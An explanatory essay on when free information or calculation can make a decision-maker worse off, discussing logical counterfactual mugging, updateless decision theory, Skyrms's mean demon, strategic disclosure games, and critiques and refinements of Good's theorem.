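The difficulty is worst for a player who calculates. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the bet is undefined for such a player, because if the digit is even, a player who checks it correctly will never find that it is odd, and there is no fact about what they would do if they did. Another commenter suggests that the predictor look for proofs of "if the digit is odd, the player pays" and "if the digit is odd, the player refuses", and go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. When the digit is even, both can be proved, because anything follows from a falsehood. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is even, both statements have short proofs that don't depend on anything about the player.

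It helps if the predictor picks the digit's position at random, because she can then ask what the player would do at a position where the digit really is odd. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* also suggests asking how the predictor chose her question. If she uses the first digit of a very large power, for example, small digits are more likely (Benford's law), so the digit is even only about 39% of the time and committing to pay is worth about \$3,850. If she always picks digits that she knows are odd, committing loses \$100.

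### Acting on an earlier commitment

*Updateless decision theory* is a proposal for handling such bets. *Embedded Agency* describes it as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do. The agent uses its starting credences to compare whole policies and follows the best one. In the bet with the predictor, the agent pays the \$100 even after working out that the digit is odd.

An updateless agent can still calculate. In the original digit game, the best policy, judged by the player's starting credences, is to compute the digit and then name it. Adding a free calculation to a policy cannot reduce its value if nobody reacts to the calculation, because the agent's policy can be to ignore the result. This restores a version of Good's theorem in which the agent chooses between policies instead of acts.

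But *Embedded Agency* notes that the theory works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. Someone about to think hard about a problem often can't do that.

With mathematics, it is also unclear which earlier self the agent should consult. For a coin, the agent can use their credences from before they saw how it landed. Mathematics has no corresponding moment, since anyone able to reason about the bet already knows some mathematics. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers an agent who must choose their decision procedure before they can compute the digit. They would want a procedure that pays. Later, they may have a proof that the digit is odd, and the demand for \$100 then looks like a demand to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. If the fact had been that obvious from the start, even the earlier self would not have agreed to pay.

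A comment on that post questions the analogy between calculating and observing. An updateless agent normally starts with a fixed set of possible worlds and learns from an observation only which of them it is in. A calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of the whole policy. The commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that anyone has a fully satisfactory way to implement the theory. Soto accepts that it is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value according to their starting credences. But those credences may be bad, and an agent who keeps acting on them may never correct the mistake. Soto expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, both for this reason and because they will more often fail to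 coordinate with each other.

These objections do not affect the calculation of \$4,950. Judged by their own credences, a player who expects the bet and can commit to paying while still uncertain about the digit should do so. It is much less clear that a player who made no commitment should pay once they know the digit.

### The mean demon

Working out what to do is also a calculation, and its result can be evidence about the outcome. Skyrms imagines a demon who is good at predicting which of two boxes a player will take. She puts \$1,000 in box A if she predicts B, and \$1,100 in box B if she predicts A. Suppose the player trusts her completely, so their credence that she predicted A equals their credence $q$ that they will take A. Box A is then worth $1{,}000(1-q)$ dollars and box B is worth $1{,}100q$ dollars.

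| Credence that one will take A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | \$500 | \$550 |
| 0 | \$1,000 | \$0 |
| 1 | \$0 | \$1,100 |
| 0.476 | \$524 | \$524 |

A player who starts at 0.5 finds that B is better. If they then become certain that they will take B, they should expect the money to be in A, and if they switch to A, they should expect it to be in B. Each calculation is correct when the player makes it, but acting on it changes the evidence, so they may go back and forth forever.

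Skyrms slows this down with condition M, under which a player who may still change their mind should move only part of the way towards the box that currently looks better. Small enough steps can bring them to 0.476, where both boxes look equally good. They could then choose at random with those odds. But the philosopher Reed Richter added a penalty for randomising, and in Skyrms's version the demon boils in oil anyone she catches doing it.

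Richter blames causal decision theory for the player's predicament. Skyrms instead blames a misuse of Good's theorem, which does not cover deliberation that may never end in a choice. The agent who could always find one more free experiment at least improved their position with each step, but the player here does not.

Another of Skyrms's examples has three shells and a very good predictor:

| Prediction | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
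|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | \$0.10 | \$0 | \$0 |
| Shell 2 | \$0 | \$10 | \$100 |
| Shell 3 | \$0 | \$200 | \$20 |

Suppose the player starts out almost certain that they won't choose shell 1, and thinks they are equally likely to choose shell 2 or shell 3. Shell 2 is then worth about \$105 and shell 3 about \$60. A player who chooses now takes shell 2, while one who keeps deliberating gets stuck between shells 2 and 3 and receives nothing. Shell 1 is the only choice that still looks best to someone who is certain they will make it, but it pays at most ten cents. Insisting on a choice that survives further reflection would therefore be very costly.

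When deliberation is free, satisfies M and is certain to end in a choice, Skyrms thinks causal decision theorists should use what it reveals about their own inclinations, but evidential decision theorists may not want to. Some defenders of evidential decision theory had hoped that a player in Newcomb's problem who noticed they were about to take one box would then recalculate and take both. Skyrms replies that an evidential decision theorist may refuse to recalculate for the same reason they refuse to look in the opaque box.

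### When others know that one has calculated

An ordinary opponent can also make free information harmful. In a game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it, because Bob will then say 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose \$1 on each high card, or 50 cents on average. If she visibly commits to never showing her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses only 25 cents.

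If Alice could not look at her card, she would also lose 25 cents. A free look would therefore cost her another 25 cents on average, unless she could commit to keeping the card hidden. The figures are the same if we replace the card with a remote digit of pi that only Alice can compute, provided Bob knows whether she has computed it. But if Bob can compute the digit himself, Alice gains nothing by staying ignorant or keeping quiet.

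*Learning the Value of Value Learning* cites a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that learning can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it. For example, suppose one person will receive \$100 if a digit is even, another will receive \$100 if it is odd, and each person's utility is the square root of the amount they receive. If they insure each other by agreeing to split the money, each gets \$50, which has a utility of about 7.1. Without the agreement, each has an expected utility of 5. If one of them has openly computed the digit, the other should refuse to split, because the first would offer to do so only after finding that they had lost. The open calculation therefore lowers each person's expected utility by about 2.1. A secret calculation would benefit the person who made it, because they could keep the \$100 if they had won and split the money if they had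 lost.

In Halpern and Pass's framework, a player's utility can depend on everyone's computations as well as everyone's acts. For example, a player may care that their program runs faster than a rival's. A calculation can then affect the payoffs even if nobody draws any conclusions from it.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Schwarz traces such failures to the proof's use of the agent's present credences, and identifies two conditions the comparison needs instead. First, each result must be equally probable whether the agent decides to learn or to choose now. Second, for any act, the agent must be as likely to get a given utility after finding out a result as they would be if the result were true but they didn't know it.

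Looking in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem violates the requirement about results. An evidential decision theorist who takes only that box without looking will probably find it full, but one who looks first will probably find it empty. The bet with the predictor violates the requirement about utilities. If the digit is even, a player committed to paying gets \$10,000 without calculating the digit, but a player who calculates it and stays free to refuse gets nothing.

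In another of Schwarz's cases, the mistake is about the value of choosing *now*. A psychologist has put \$1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the player would pick without any evidence. The player doesn't know which box that is, so each seems to be worth \$0.50. But choosing now is worth \$1 if the psychologist is right, since the money will be in whichever box the player picks. Following a note that names the correct box 90% of the time would be worth only \$0.90. The same could happen with arithmetic. A quizmaster might ask about a digit of pi that she expects the player to guess correctly, and a player who calculates with 90% accuracy would then do worse than one who guesses.

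Schwarz also objects that the list of results may not cover every possibility, although Good's proof requires it to. Someone who learns that a digit is 7 also learns that they know it is 7. This extra fact can matter, as it did for the reader who found out who the villain was in a crime novel. But if each result includes the fact that the agent has learned it, none of the results is true when the agent does not learn, so the list omits that case.

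Most of these problems arise for observation and calculation alike:

| Case | What learning changes | What is different about calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Look in Newcomb's problem | How likely the box is to be full, on the evidential theory | Nothing |
| Looking out of the window | What the player infers about the prediction | Nothing |
| Bet with the predictor | The payoff under the other result | The other result may be impossible, so the payoff may be undefined |
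| Alice's card | What Bob infers | Bob may be able to calculate the answer too |
| Mean demon | Where the money seems to be | The evidence comes from the player's own reasoning |

### Making one's act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle than Good's theorem, which they call *Conditionality*: rational agents will make their act depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can freely do so. Suppose someone can bet on heads or on tails. If they can also make the bet depend on whether it rains, they have four options: heads in any weather, tails in any weather, heads if it rains and tails otherwise, or tails if it rains and heads otherwise. The best of these four cannot be worse than the better of the original two bets, because the four include both.

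This argument requires only that the agent's preferences can be represented by assigning a number to each option, not conditionalization or even expected utility. The agent also does not have to learn the answer. They could program a computer to find a digit of pi and place the bet accordingly, without ever seeing the digit.

Good's theorem follows from Conditionality if two further assumptions hold. First, what the agent learns must be the complete answer to a question they could have specified beforehand, which is not true of a glance at the unmarked clock. Second, choosing after learning the answer must lead to the same outcome as choosing in advance what to do for each possible answer.

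Ahmed and Salow illustrate a failure of the latter assumption with the Allais paradox. In this version, someone draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ but $a_4$ to $a_3$. This conflicts with expected utility theory because the two pairs differ only in the last column, where both options in each pair pay the same. If these people learn that the number is 11 or less, the two pairs become the same choice, so they will be willing to take the option they now reject in at least one pair. If they learn that the number is 12 or more, they will be indifferent within each pair. So they have a reason not to find out before making at least one of the choices, whether by looking at the number or by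 calculating it from the digits of pi. But they lose nothing by deciding in advance what to do for each answer, because they can decide to take the option they now prefer whatever the answer is.

The bet with the predictor violates the same assumption. In advance, the player would choose the rule "pay if the digit is odd", which is worth \$4,950. After calculating, they choose as if they had adopted the rule "refuse if the digit is odd", which is worth nothing.

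Choosing a rule can also avoid the impossible supposition. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that the agent write a program that computes the digit and pays if it is odd. The predictor can inspect the instruction to pay without imagining that an even digit is odd. The bet then has a definite payoff if the predictor rewards the rule itself and can recognise it in the program.

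Conditionality does not guarantee that an agent will value the rules correctly. The player with credence 0.05 in each of the ten digits would undervalue the rule "name whatever digit the computer finds", just as they undervalued computing the digit themselves. Having more options would not harm them, but they would miss the one that is certain to be best.
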